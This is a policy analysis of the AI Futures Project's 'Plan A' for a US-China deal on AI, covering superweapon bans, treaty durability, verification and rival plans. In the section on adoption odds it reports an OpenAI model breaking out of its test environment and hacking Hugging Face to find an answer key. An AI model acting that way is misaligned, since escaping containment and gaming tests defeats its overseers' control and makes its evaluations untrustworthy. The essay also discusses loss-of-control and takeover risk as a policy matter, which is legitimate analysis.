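Behaviour is harder to change with money. Respirators have to fit, and people have to wear them for weeks. Officials would also have to act on a few strange samples before anybody was sure there was an outbreak, even though a false alarm would make people less willing to cooperate next time. Governments could help by running drills and paying workers to stay at home, but trust between officials and the public takes years to build.

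The respirators, the purifiers and 200,000 software proofs would together cost about $3 trillion, or 3 per cent of Larsen's budget. This rough estimate leaves out installation and maintenance, but a worked-out plan would still need to specify how to spend the rest of the budget. Shelters, drone defences and spare power stations are plausible candidates, and they could be very expensive. If the most useful measures turn out to cost only a few trillion dollars, governments needn't wait for explosive growth before buying them.

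### The dilemma over superweapons

Larsen worries that a country could gain a military advantage by secretly breaking a ban. He also fears that having no ban would lead to an arms race that could destroy the planet.

| | The rival holds back | The rival builds superweapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Both sides agree to a ban, and one keeps it** | Neither side has superweapons | The rival has a secret monopoly |
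| **No ban, and one side builds openly** | That side has a monopoly, and the rival has reason to strike before it is ready | An open arms race |

Governments are currently in the bottom row. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) describes a January order to make the American military an "AI-first" force. The order mentions the AI arms race as an established fact. In September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Mahmood (2026) complains in *The AI accord leaves weapons out* that it does nothing about autonomous weapons.

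Whether a ban would be safer depends on how well inspectors can detect cheating and on whether attack or defence is stronger. A simple model makes this clearer:

risk with a ban = chance the rival cheats × chance it escapes detection × chance its weapon succeeds

In an example with invented numbers, the rival has a 50 per cent chance of cheating. If defence is stronger than attack, a secret weapon succeeds 20 per cent of the time, and an open arms race has a 5 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If attack is stronger, those figures rise to 80 and 40 per cent.

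| | Ban, 90% chance of detection | Ban, 20% chance of detection | No ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence is stronger | 1% | 8% | 5% |
| Attack is stronger | 4% | 32% | 40% |

If detection is good, the ban is much safer than no ban, whether attack or defence has the advantage. If detection is poor and defences are strong, the ban is slightly worse, because honest countries give up their weapons and get little assurance in return. If detection is poor and attack is stronger, both options are terrible, and improving inspections or defences would do more good than choosing the better option.

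In the model, conquest by a cheat and a war that destroys the planet are equally bad. Anyone who thinks the war would be worse should be more willing to accept a ban. The model also leaves out the chance that the ban collapses openly.

The chance of detecting a secret programme depends heavily on how long the weapon takes to build. If inspectors have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding the programme, they have an 89 per cent chance of finding one that takes ten years, but only a 36 per cent chance if it takes two. Astral Codex Ten estimates that a covert project would take more than a decade, assuming it needs an intelligence explosion first. A narrower weapon might take much less time.

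Spending on defence would make a ban safer by reducing the chance that a secret weapon succeeds, but some defences could have the opposite effect. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences because a country with good ones might think it could attack and survive the retaliation. Software proofs and air purifiers pose less of this danger if both sides get them. A country that pays for a defence plan should therefore share as much of it as it can with the other.

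### What made earlier limits checkable

In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) describes the early 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments couldn't always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but inspectors could also act as spies. Each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to accept. The treaty the two sides signed later that year didn't cover underground tests, the kind that needed intrusive inspections.

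The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 went further by abolishing all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors watched the gates of a missile factory in each country. Because the limit was zero, inspectors didn't need to know how many missiles a country had, and a single banned missile would prove a violation. Even so, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, Russia denied it, and the two governments never agreed on the facts.

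Both treaties limited large objects or events that instruments could pick up from a distance or inspectors could count at a gate. Much of AI is harder to check. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas governments would learn of a dangerous AI project from experts who often disagree. It also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling such disputes. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design.

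Daley argues that AI analysis would help inspectors find violations, but also work out military secrets from the same data. Governments would then restrict what inspectors see, and domestic opponents of the treaty would use the resulting uncertainty to demand more inspections. An AI auditor that reports only what both governments have agreed it may disclose could weaken this cycle, if both trusted it.

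Many specialists doubt that arms control suits AI at all. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) argues that traditional arms control suits advanced AI badly. Dodge and Hochberg's *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) opposes AI arms control outright. Its argument starts from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power. Mahmood adds that past nuclear treaties set equal limits for countries of roughly equal strength, and knows of none that made the leader in a critical technology give up its advantage.

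This is a serious objection to a ban signed in 2029, when the United States is well ahead, but a weaker one by the mid-2030s, when Plan A expects many countries to have caught up. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a country's own AIs are much more likely to turn on it than its nuclear warheads are to go off by accident, so even the leading country has a reason to want limits.

Daley describes a weaker bargain in which countries may keep developing AI but must declare large training runs in advance. A similar deal for weapons would let both sides do research but require them to announce tests and production. A country that cheated would gain less, because its rival could already be working on a defence, but each announcement could also give the other side a reason to speed up. This may still be more realistic than a ban on research, since Hamamoto notes that AI 2040: Plan A expects militaries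 to prepare offensive options under any plan, including Plan A itself.

### Facts that would settle the question

Larsen suggests first studying which superweapons AIs in the human range could help build, then the balance between attack and defence, and then whether the defences are politically feasible. The answers may well differ from weapon to weapon.

| Possible weapon | What inspectors could look for | What would decide the policy |
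|---|---|---|
| Mass-produced autonomous drones | Factories, motors, batteries and test flights | How quickly a civilian robot factory could switch to making drones |
| Automated cyberattacks | Little apart from the use of compute | Whether defenders can install repairs faster than attackers find flaws |
| Sensors that find submarines | Trials at sea and large sensor networks | Whether submarines could find new ways to hide |

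Drones look the most suitable for a ban, because building a useful number of them takes a lot of manufacturing. They are also the closest to being a real threat. Mahmood reports that AI-powered Ukrainian drones recently damaged three data centres belonging to Yandex, a Russian technology company. But Plan A's economy would be full of factories that make robots. If one of them could switch to making drones in a week, inspectors might find no violation until it was too late to respond. The treaty would have to limit the factories, or keep them where a rival could destroy them, as Plan A already intends.

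It would also have to consider how fast each economy grows. Astral Codex Ten gives an example in which the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. The United States could then win a war with ordinary weapons, even if both countries had fully complied with a ban on superweapons.

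A ban on developing cyberattacks would be nearly impossible to check, since a government can develop them on the same computers it uses to test its own defences. It seems better to spend on software proofs and faster repairs, with a rule against attacking hospitals, power grids and the systems that control nuclear weapons. The rule wouldn't stop research, but it would give governments an agreed reason to retaliate if it were broken.

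Submarines protect a country's nuclear missiles from a surprise attack. In a paper on international security, OpenAI imagines AI making progress in undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030, which would add up to a century of progress at today's pace by 2040. A country that could suddenly find all its rival's submarines might be able to destroy them before they fired. The sensors harm nobody and have civilian uses, so negotiators looking only for weapons could easily leave them out of a treaty.

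Researchers could begin by estimating how long each of these programmes would take with 1 per cent of the world's compute, and what it would have to build or test in the open. They should also estimate how long the resulting lead would last. A government that expected its lead to disappear in six months might be tempted to attack at once, or might decide the lead was too brief to justify the risk of getting caught.

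## Whether the deal could be struck and would last

Any limit on AI, whether it covers weapons or research, protects people only for as long as governments keep to it. Plan A's authors give their own deal roughly even odds of lasting. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, reports that they estimate a 48 per cent chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years. If the yearly risk, h, stays constant, then

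(1 − h)¹⁰ = 0.52, so h = 1 − 0.52^(1/10) ≈ 6.3%

In the scenario, the deal has to last 11 years, from 2029 to 2040. The table shows how likely that is at several levels of yearly risk of failure.

| Yearly risk | Deal still sound after 3 years | After 6 years, when AI matches top experts | After 11 years, at superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 68% | 46% | 25% |
| 6.3% (the authors' estimate) | 82% | 68% | 49% |
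| 3% | 91% | 83% | 72% |
| 2% | 94% | 89% | 80% |

The two governments would have to cut the yearly risk of the deal failing by about two-thirds to give it an 80 per cent chance of lasting until 2040. A deal that failed in 2035 would still have gained six years, but the race would then restart with far more compute unless each side had actually destroyed the other's new data centres.

### How long similar agreements have lasted

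In his list for the AI Futures Project, Larsen asks for a more serious look at base rates, meaning the share of similar past agreements that failed within a given time. Calculating a base rate requires deciding which agreements are similar and what counts as failure. Seven arms agreements that included hostile governments show how much the rate depends on the definition of failure.

| Agreement | Began | First open break | Serious secret breach in the first ten years |
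|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | 2002, when the United States withdrew | Yes, a Soviet radar |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | None | Yes, a Soviet weapons programme |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | 1988 | 2014, when the United States accused Russia of cheating | None known |
| START I | 1994 | None before it expired in 2009 | None known |
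| Agreed Framework with North Korea | 1994 | 2002 | Yes, uranium enrichment |
| New START | 2011 | 2023, when Russia suspended it | None known |
| Iran nuclear deal | 2015 | 2018, when the United States withdrew | None known |

Of the seven agreements, only those with North Korea and Iran broke openly within ten years, a failure rate of 29 per cent. If secret breaches count too, four failed, or 57 per cent. The authors' 48 per cent lies between these figures, but one more failure would raise either of them by 14 points, so a proper study needs many more cases.

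Many of the available cases don't resemble Plan A. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 per cent of arms control agreements have no oversight. Countries concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, but the Uppsala researchers think verified compliance has been dying out for thirty years. Giving recent decades more weight in the base rate would probably make it worse for Plan A.

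How each agreement ended may be more useful to know than the overall rate. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* attributes the unravelling of American and Russian arms control partly to President George W. Bush's wish for missile defences that the ABM Treaty banned, and partly to the long worsening of relations between the two countries. When President Trump left the Iran deal, international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying. Better inspection equipment would not have saved either agreement. Friedman likewise argues that monitoring under Plan A can show that a country has broken a rule, but can't give a government a reason to stay in the deal as technology, leaders and relative power change.

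Cheating doesn't always end an agreement. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, the Soviet Union broke the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, but it still wanted the treaty and corrected the violation. Russia later breached the INF Treaty, which it no longer wanted, and never corrected the breach. That treaty ended in 2019.

### What is different about Plan A

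One way Plan A differs from past agreements, according to Larsen, is that it is a much bigger deal. A government could gain more by breaking it than by hiding a few missiles, but would also lose more if everybody broke it. The speed of change probably makes Plan A more fragile. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years before an American president wanted to leave it. With the economy nearly doubling every year, the balance of power could shift as much in a few years as it did in those 30, and terms that seemed fair in 2029 might look absurd by 2033.

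On the other hand, the checks would be much stronger. Foreign inspectors would work inside the data centres all year, and a government that left would expect to lose most of its compute. Its citizens would also have something to lose. Mowshowitz explains that the authors reject Plan S, the full halt, because they expect it to be unstable. They think a lasting deal has to allow some progress and pay people a dividend.

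Kokotajlo prefers to compare Plan A to the Soviet-American alliance in the Second World War rather than to a treaty. He tells Rodriguez and Cox that officials from the two countries, which had been close to enemies, planned the war together continuously, even while Soviet spies were penetrating the Manhattan Project. He expects Plan A to involve hundreds of officials on each side in constant contact. That contact could settle many problems before they became crises. But the wartime alliance had an enemy everyone could see, and it broke down within about two years of victory. Plan A could lose support in a similar way if it prevents disasters and voters conclude that the danger was never real.

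### Making the deal harder to leave

The agreement's legal form would affect the risk of withdrawal. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* describes legally binding treaties as the most stable form of arms control because they are comparatively difficult to leave. In the United States, a treaty needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate, whereas an executive agreement like the one in SALT I needs only a simple majority in both houses. The Iran deal had neither kind of approval. A president in a hurry might start with an executive agreement and seek a treaty later.

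Countries can leave even a treaty, as the United States did with both the ABM and INF treaties on six months' notice. If a country left the Plan A deal, the race that followed might last less than six months, so inspectors would have to stay and the limits on training would have to remain in force until the notice period ended.

Changes of leader could be a particular threat to the deal. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of failing after each of the American elections of 2032 and 2036, and a 3 per cent chance in each of the other nine years. Its chance of lasting until 2040 is 0.97⁹ × 0.8², or 49 per cent, the same as under the authors' estimate. Halving the risk in the ordinary years would raise that to 56 per cent, while cutting the election risk from 20 to 5 per cent would raise it to 69 per cent. Negotiators could try to reduce the election risk by bringing both American parties into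 the talks and making sure that the citizen's dividend reaches voters before the first election.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare in an August interview that he wants policymakers to hold war games in which someone is assigned to break the plan. He cited a game the Japanese navy held before the Battle of Midway, in which the officer playing the Americans ambushed the Japanese fleet from the north. The planners dismissed the result, and the Americans then did much the same thing. In a game about Plan A, one team could play a president who won the 2032 election by promising to leave the deal.

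Arms control sceptics want something similar. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) concludes from a century of cases that American negotiators will keep signing agreements that disadvantage their country unless a designated red team guards against recurring mistakes. Supporters of Plan A could appoint such a team. If it included real opponents of the deal, its approval would also help the deal in the Senate.

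### The odds of adoption

Individual authors give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance, according to Friedman. Rodriguez and Cox report a range of 5 to 20 per cent for Plan A or something like it. In the Lawfare interview, host Kevin Frazier said that Kokotajlo had recently raised his estimate for Plan A from 15 to 18 per cent and lowered his estimate for Plan D, the unrestrained race, from 30 to 20. He changed them because an OpenAI model had broken out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, to look for an answer key, an incident described in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

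If the deal, once adopted, had a 49 per cent chance of lasting until 2040, a 3 to 15 per cent chance of adoption would mean only about a 1.5 to 7 per cent chance of both happening.

Friedman says the authors are honest about these numbers, but argues that they can't stress-test a policy while assuming the political transformation it depends on. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the authors reply to a similar complaint that they expect reality to diverge from their plan, as it did from the plans for the Normandy invasion, but think nobody could have coordinated the invasion without plans. Mowshowitz adds that months of lockdown and trillions of dollars in handouts looked impossible in January 2020.

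That is a good answer to people who dismiss Plan A because it is unlikely. It doesn't fully answer Friedman, because the planners of an invasion also study whether their allies will turn up. His most specific complaint is that the authors give each country the strengths of both. In the scenario, America gains China's ability to direct industry, and China gains America's openness to independent audits. The authors partly answer the point about America in their reply to Krier, where they note that a president can already use emergency production powers to take control of a company. It is much harder to see why the Communist Party would let independent auditors examine military-linked projects and publish what they find.

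### Whether any terms would suit both sides

Friedman also argues that Plan A mistakes a shared interest for a bargain. It attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington would be most likely to reject. If the terms preserved a decisive American lead, China's leaders would see them as containment. One commentator in Mowshowitz's collection thinks China might accept equality with America but would never sign a deal that enshrined American superiority. Mowshowitz concedes that, if so, there are probably no terms both countries would accept.

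A simple model with invented numbers shows when such terms exist. In it, each government cares only about its share of control over AI, and a catastrophe would leave both with nothing. America thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning if a race doesn't end in catastrophe, while China, which expects to catch up, puts its own chance at 40 per cent. The two estimates add up to more than 100 per cent because the governments disagree about the odds. With a deal, the risk of catastrophe is 5 per cent.

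If both governments think a race is 50 per cent likely to end in catastrophe, racing is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to America and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to China. A deal is worth 0.95 times a country's share. America would therefore accept any share above 42 per cent and China any share above 21 per cent, leaving plenty of room to negotiate. If both put the risk of catastrophe at only 10 per cent, America would demand 76 per cent and China 38 per cent, and no division could satisfy both. With these numbers, a deal is possible only if both think a race is more than about 21 per cent likely to end in catastrophe.

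So fear can make a deal possible, as the authors hope, but only if both governments are quite frightened. The model also holds the shares fixed, but a real deal would have to stay acceptable as the shares changed.

### Who decides what is too dangerous

Governments that agreed on the terms would still need a way to settle disputes. In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn objects that the AI Futures Project explains in detail how governments would monitor and destroy compute, but says little about how they would agree on what compute may be used for.

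In the scenario, for example, Chinese regulators want to go ahead with continual learning and American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain, threaten and yell, and Xi accepts a ban if America adopts one too. The authors expect such disputes to produce worldwide bans on whatever most nations, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

1a3orn answers that countries sign agreements partly to escape this kind of bargaining. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, should let a weaker country win a case it would lose if power decided the outcome. 1a3orn also suspects that the gap in Plan A is no accident, since any procedure that suited America would tend not to suit China. A body with only two members would have no one to break a tie, and in a larger one neither power would want to give someone else the deciding vote.

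One of Plan A's authors replied that research transparency and the threat of compute destruction would significantly improve on the present even if governments handled everything else case by case. 1a3orn responded that the lack of structure would also make the deal harder to sign, because a leader would be exchanging a diffuse and uncertain danger from AI for the definite danger that a rival could cripple the country's economy during an unrelated quarrel.

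This is the better argument, though the World Trade Organization is a discouraging model. Its appeals body stopped working in 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges. A procedure that neither side could lose might last longer. For example, either government could suspend a disputed technique everywhere for six months while scientists from both countries tested it. A government might use suspensions to extract concessions, so the deal could limit each side to two or three a year.

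### What China's leaders might want

Larsen asks for analysis of how the Chinese Communist Party would view a deal like Plan A. So far the authors have said, in their reply to Krier, that the status quo is terrible for China and that its leaders will "wake up" to this as AI improves and America stays ahead.

Chinese officials already discuss the dangers of AI. In April 2025, Xi told a Politburo study session that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for early-warning and emergency-response systems, and for self-reliance in advanced chips and basic software. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, and in September 2025 Chinese authorities published a safety framework that covers the risk of losing control of AI.

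These statements give the authors some encouragement, but they also support Friedman's view that they mistake a difference in priorities for a lack of information. Chinese leaders might fully understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under foreign inspection. Friedman says the Party regards technological self-reliance as essential to its own security and uses AI to manage social stability. Plan A would expose sensitive research and limit what the military may build.

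States might also sign to protect stability. CNAS (2022), a study of arms control from ancient times to the present, found that states may try to limit a weapon that is especially disruptive to political or social stability. Mass unemployment would certainly be disruptive, and in the scenario it is one of the worries that lead China to negotiate.

China may also doubt that it is losing. 1a3orn puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months, and lists many industries where China leads, including batteries, electricity, drones and industrial robots. The author who replied accepted that China would have less reason to want a deal if it caught up, but thought America would then have more reason to want one. The side that is ahead will always be more reluctant, so the best time for a deal may be when neither government is confident of winning.

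Some Americans would distrust China even if it signed a deal. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American think tank, argues that China knows it is behind in foundation models and hardware, so it gains by slowing others down while it tries to speed up. The United States could help test this with small requests, such as visits to one civilian data centre in each country or a joint investigation of an AI accident. A refusal would suggest that Plan A is hopeless for now, while acceptance would be much better evidence of China's sincerity than a speech.

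Other countries would have demands too. Friedman expects Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to bargain for security guarantees, technology and exemptions, although Astral Codex Ten calls the other chip-making countries "client states kept on very short leashes". The Netherlands has leverage because it is home to the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. Taiwan is a harder case because it makes most of those chips and China claims it as its own territory. Kokotajlo gave Lawfare a conflict over Taiwan as his example of how the deal might break down.

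### Signs of American interest

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the letter was very encouraging, especially since OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. He read their response as a step away from Plan D. The letter is still far from Plan A, because its signers want governments to be able to slow AI down, and governments could gain that ability without ever using it.

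In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that concern about catastrophic risk had put AI at the top of the agenda for the two presidents' next meeting. The rest of the title adds that they shouldn't be counted out either. A place on the agenda is a small step, but few people would have expected it in 2025. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) quotes analysts who fear that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

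Kokotajlo now thinks America should regulate its own companies before it seeks a deal, and then invite China to match the rules. He favors this order partly because the public wants regulation whatever China does. Rodriguez and Cox report that he also argues Chinese progress depends largely on American progress, so slowing America would slow China too. If that is right, the first step doesn't require China's agreement. A deal built on existing American law might also survive a change of president more easily than one based on a single leader's promise.

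Kokotajlo also takes seriously a criticism from Richard Ngo, who helped critique the scenario. Ngo thinks the authors reinforce the idea of a race by writing about it so much, when neither country can win a race to build AI that nobody controls. Kokotajlo replied that they wanted to start from the views Washington policymakers already hold, but that Ngo may be right.

### Filtered transparency and other easier versions

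Larsen asks whether some variant of Plan A would be much easier to pass while keeping many of its benefits. His example is replacing total research transparency with filtered transparency, though he doesn't say what the filter would remove. In one version, inspectors from both governments would see all AI research, and the public would see only what the governments chose to release.

American companies and security agencies would probably prefer a filter to total transparency, but it would weaken several protections. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that total transparency would let outsiders notice if a regulator was punishing a company it disliked, and let scientists study an accident without waiting for the company to release details. Total transparency would also help courts and legislators see whether a president was training AIs to serve him personally. With a filter, governments could hide evidence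 of their own abuses.

The filter would also hide less from China than its American supporters might hope, because Chinese inspectors would still see everything. It would instead shut out independent researchers and companies in countries with no inspectors of their own.

A delay might be a better filter. Companies could immediately publish what they train their AIs to value and how they test them, but wait a year before publishing methods that make training more efficient. A covert project that relied on published research would then always be a year behind. If algorithms became 3.5 times more efficient each year, the project would need 3.5 times as much compute to keep up. If the Consortium held the improvement to 1.5-fold, it would need only 1.5 times as much, so the delay would help most when the rest of the plan was working badly. Honest companies that weren't in the lead would also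 be a year behind, and China would have less reason to sign.

A commenter on the launch post, *AI 2040 Plan A*, would go much further and restrict AI knowledge to vetted people who face criminal penalties for spreading it. The commenter accepts that this would drastically slow research and considers the slowdown most of the benefit. The restriction would also end nearly all public scrutiny of the people allowed to continue the research.

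Other easier versions keep the transparency and change something else.

| Variant | Why it might be easier | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A without compute destruction | No country has to put its data centres within a rival's reach | The fail-safe if the deal collapses |
| Friedman's gradual approach | It starts with hotlines, shared tests and limited inspections | Time, if superintelligence is only a few years away |
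| Buterin's agreed triggers | People who doubt the danger can sign without expecting to pay for it | An early start |

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that the first of these is possible but riskier than the full plan. Friedman would add reversible concessions, such as relief from export controls conditional on China's conduct, and treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. This approach seems the most realistic way to build trust. But the United States and the Soviet Union took nearly 25 years to move from the partial test ban to the INF Treaty's inspections, and the scenario puts the deal about three years from now.

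Vitalik Buterin proposes that both sides of the argument agree in advance on what would justify a slowdown, such as unemployment above 25 per cent or an engineered super-pandemic. Mowshowitz likes this in theory but doubts that anybody would honour the agreement, since AI developers have already rushed past several supposed red lines. A law that took effect automatically would be harder to ignore than a promise. The triggers would also have to come early, because AI might already have automated its own research by the time unemployment reached 25 per cent.

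Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, thinks that Plan A would work fairly well even if implemented partially or clumsily, and that a poor version could develop into a better one. He considers verification and very strong transparency the core of the plan. If so, negotiators could safely give up the robot cap or the data centres in Mongolia, but should be reluctant to filter the research.

A commenter on 1a3orn's critique argues that any plan that protects the public from concentrated power has a close variant without that protection, and that the governments in charge would prefer the variant. The commenter's example is a version of Plan A that drops the limits on storing people's conversations with AI. The two governments could drop public access to research in the same way, since they could verify each other's compliance without it.

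## Writing rival plans in the same detail

A government that rejects even an easier version of Plan A may still want another way through the intelligence explosion. Larsen first asks people to write the other plans out as concrete scenarios. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that Kokotajlo gave several justifications for publishing Plan A, and that the one he remembers best is that it should serve as a floor. Anyone who proposes a ban on data centres or a job retraining scheme should be able to say what the proposal would lead to, and whether that outcome is as good as Plan A's. The comparison is uneven for now, because Plan A has a year-by-year story and more than a dozen supplements, while its rivals mostly have treaty drafts and lists of recommendations.

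### What a story can expose

To apply scenario scrutiny, a writer picks a starting date, adds the policy, and keeps asking what happens next. At each step the writer also checks whether any government or company could do better by acting differently and, if so, explains why it doesn't.

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (2025) tries this on a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In the abstract, the law gives companies a reason to be careful. In the scenario, Congress passes it in 2026. By 2027 a leading American company is using an AI that speeds up its research 50-fold, but the company can't tell whether the AI is aligned, and a Chinese competitor is two months behind. The company can carry on and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and lose its lead. The law hardly affects this choice, since no court would be left to award damages after an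 AI takeover. It might still prevent some careless product launches, which is a good reason to pass it.

The method also changed Plan A. The team wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had automated coding, then realised that much of the equipment for checking such a pause didn't exist. So the team added a crash programme to develop verification earlier in the story, which changed its recommendations for what governments should do now.

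One reader objects that asking what serves each country's interests makes no sense when leaders such as President Trump act on ego or whim. That is a fair warning about predictions, but a writer can include an erratic president as easily as a calculating one. The team treats a plausible success story as a minimum standard for a plan, one that a bad plan can also meet.

### Whether detail fixes too much in advance

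Séb Krier, who works at an AI company and used to work for the British government, dislikes the scenario format itself. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* quotes his argument that a scenario fixes disputed assumptions, which readers then have to argue within, and that it is fairly easy to design one that favours a particular outcome. He adds that scenarios mix description, prediction and recommendation, so the detail can make a story seem more coherent than it is. Krier thinks governments should keep their options open and learn by trial and error, and that a step-by-step plan for AI and the whole economy ends up resembling central planning.

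The authors reply that coherent scenarios are hard to write, and that they often had to drop ideas they liked because these contradicted another part of the plan. They wish they had separated prediction from recommendation better. But they say that calling Plan A rigid is the opposite of the truth, because it would give companies and regulators ten more years to experiment in public before superintelligence.

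Both sides have a point, partly because they are discussing different things. Plan A's story leaves plenty of room for trial and error, but it rests on fixed assumptions about how fast AI improves and what it does to the economy. Checking the story for contradictions doesn't test those assumptions. A story with ten independent steps, each 80 per cent likely, has only about an 11 per cent chance of happening as written. The team also warns that people overrate the likelihood of events they can easily imagine.

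Some readers thought the reply treated Krier unfairly. One asked which of the quotations listed as "false representations" were only disagreements, and another found the tone too angry. One of the authors responded that all the quotations were misleading to some degree, but accepted that Plan A involves governments in AI more than they are now, which is a real drawback for anyone who expects them to use that power badly.

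Richard Ngo, whom the team paid to criticise its drafts, recommended removing every date after the start of the deal, since nobody can know how fast alignment research will go or what citizens will vote for. Mowshowitz disagrees, because a story needs dates and critics would have mocked one without them. Writing several stories would be a better remedy than removing the dates. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* offers five, from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion, so that policymakers can test one policy against all of them. A thorough comparison would need several stories as well as the several plans Larsen asks for.

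### Plan S: an indefinite halt

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would rather stop completely. In Mowshowitz's collection of reactions, Soares says people who rely on AIs to help with alignment will probably settle on wrong answers. He doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks attempting it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S.

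MIRI has already drafted the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence. The paper argues that a halt would also reduce mass unemployment, misuse and geopolitical instability, so people who don't worry about misaligned AI might support it too. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's post suggests turning MIRI's work into a scenario, along with *A Narrow Path*. That plan, by the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years while countries build international institutions to manage it.

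The scenario's branch for Plan S is short. *AI 2040 Plan S*, an AI-generated podcast about it, describes a worldwide halt by 2030 in which existing AIs keep running but all new training and research on algorithms stops, so regulators wouldn't have to judge which experiments are safe. But the podcast also reports the authors' estimate that progress would slow "at least tenfold", which may not be enough. In the branch where everybody races, superintelligence arrives about a year after Plan A's controls would take full effect. At a tenth of that speed, it would take about ten years and arrive around 2040, the same date as in Plan A.

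Agreeing on when to restart may be harder than stopping. Larsen lists four possible conditions: progress on alignment, working lie detectors, uploads (computer copies of human brains) and enhanced human intelligence. They solve different problems. Lie detectors could help governments trust one another, but wouldn't show whether an AI was safe. Enhanced researchers might solve alignment, but if enhancement works only on embryos, the first would need about 25 years to grow up and train. The authors' estimate implies that Plan A has a 6.3 per cent risk of failure each year. A halt with the same yearly risk would have a 20 per cent chance of lasting 25 years. An even chance would require a yearly risk below 2.7 per cent, but the authors expect a halt to be less stable than Plan A.

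*Close the Gates* (2023) leaves open how a restart would be decided. It argues that AI below superhuman level can provide nearly all the benefits people want, and that humanity can always decide later to go further. That is reassuring if everyone agrees to wait, but the paper offers no way to settle a dispute between a government that thinks it is time to go further and one that doesn't.

Krier points out that the world would be far worse off if it had paused at GPT-2, because researchers have learned so much from later models. The authors answer that Plan A pauses only after scaling AI to about the highest level people can control. Supporters of Plan S can't give that answer, but they could reply that the models of 2029 would give researchers much more to study than GPT-2 did. A scenario for Plan S should therefore show what alignment researchers do day to day during the halt, and whether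 frozen models are good enough for that work.

### Domestic regulation first

Ngo thinks Plan A gets the order wrong. He expects AI to cause serious political conflict inside both countries well before superintelligence. Republicans remember a decade of social media censorship and fear that AI will be worse, while Democrats fear the power of entrepreneurs such as Elon Musk. China's leaders care most about stability. Each government would have its own reasons to be careful, whatever the other did. Ngo also argues that a treaty would be sturdier if it built on existing domestic law, and that leaders could use a deal imposed from the top to gain power at home.

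In Larsen's version, the United States first regulates its companies strictly enough to reduce the risk of an AI takeover to an acceptable level. Other countries may do the same, and then nobody needs a treaty. If they don't, the United States moves to something like Plan A. This way, the United States doesn't have to wait for China's consent before making its own companies safer. Kokotajlo has since come to favor the same order. The team's proposals for limiting research compute, and for audited reports on how companies use it, could make up much of the plan's first chapter.

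The hardest step is slowing down before China has agreed to do anything. Suppose the United States is eight months ahead, and a law slows its companies 2.5-fold, the effect that Larsen's rule of thumb gives for cutting research from 66 to 20 per cent of compute. If China kept its present speed, it would catch up in about 13 months:

months to catch up = lead / (China's speed − America's speed) = 8 / (1 − 0.4) ≈ 13

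If Chinese progress depends on American progress as much as Kokotajlo thinks, the law would slow China too. At 60% of its present speed, China would need 40 months to catch up. The case for going first therefore depends a lot on how strong this link is. Nobody has measured it, and a scenario would have to commit to a number.

The rival plan would also have to specify when domestic rules turn into a treaty. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures. If the two governments did this while Congress was still debating a law, they could have inspectors ready before China caught up.

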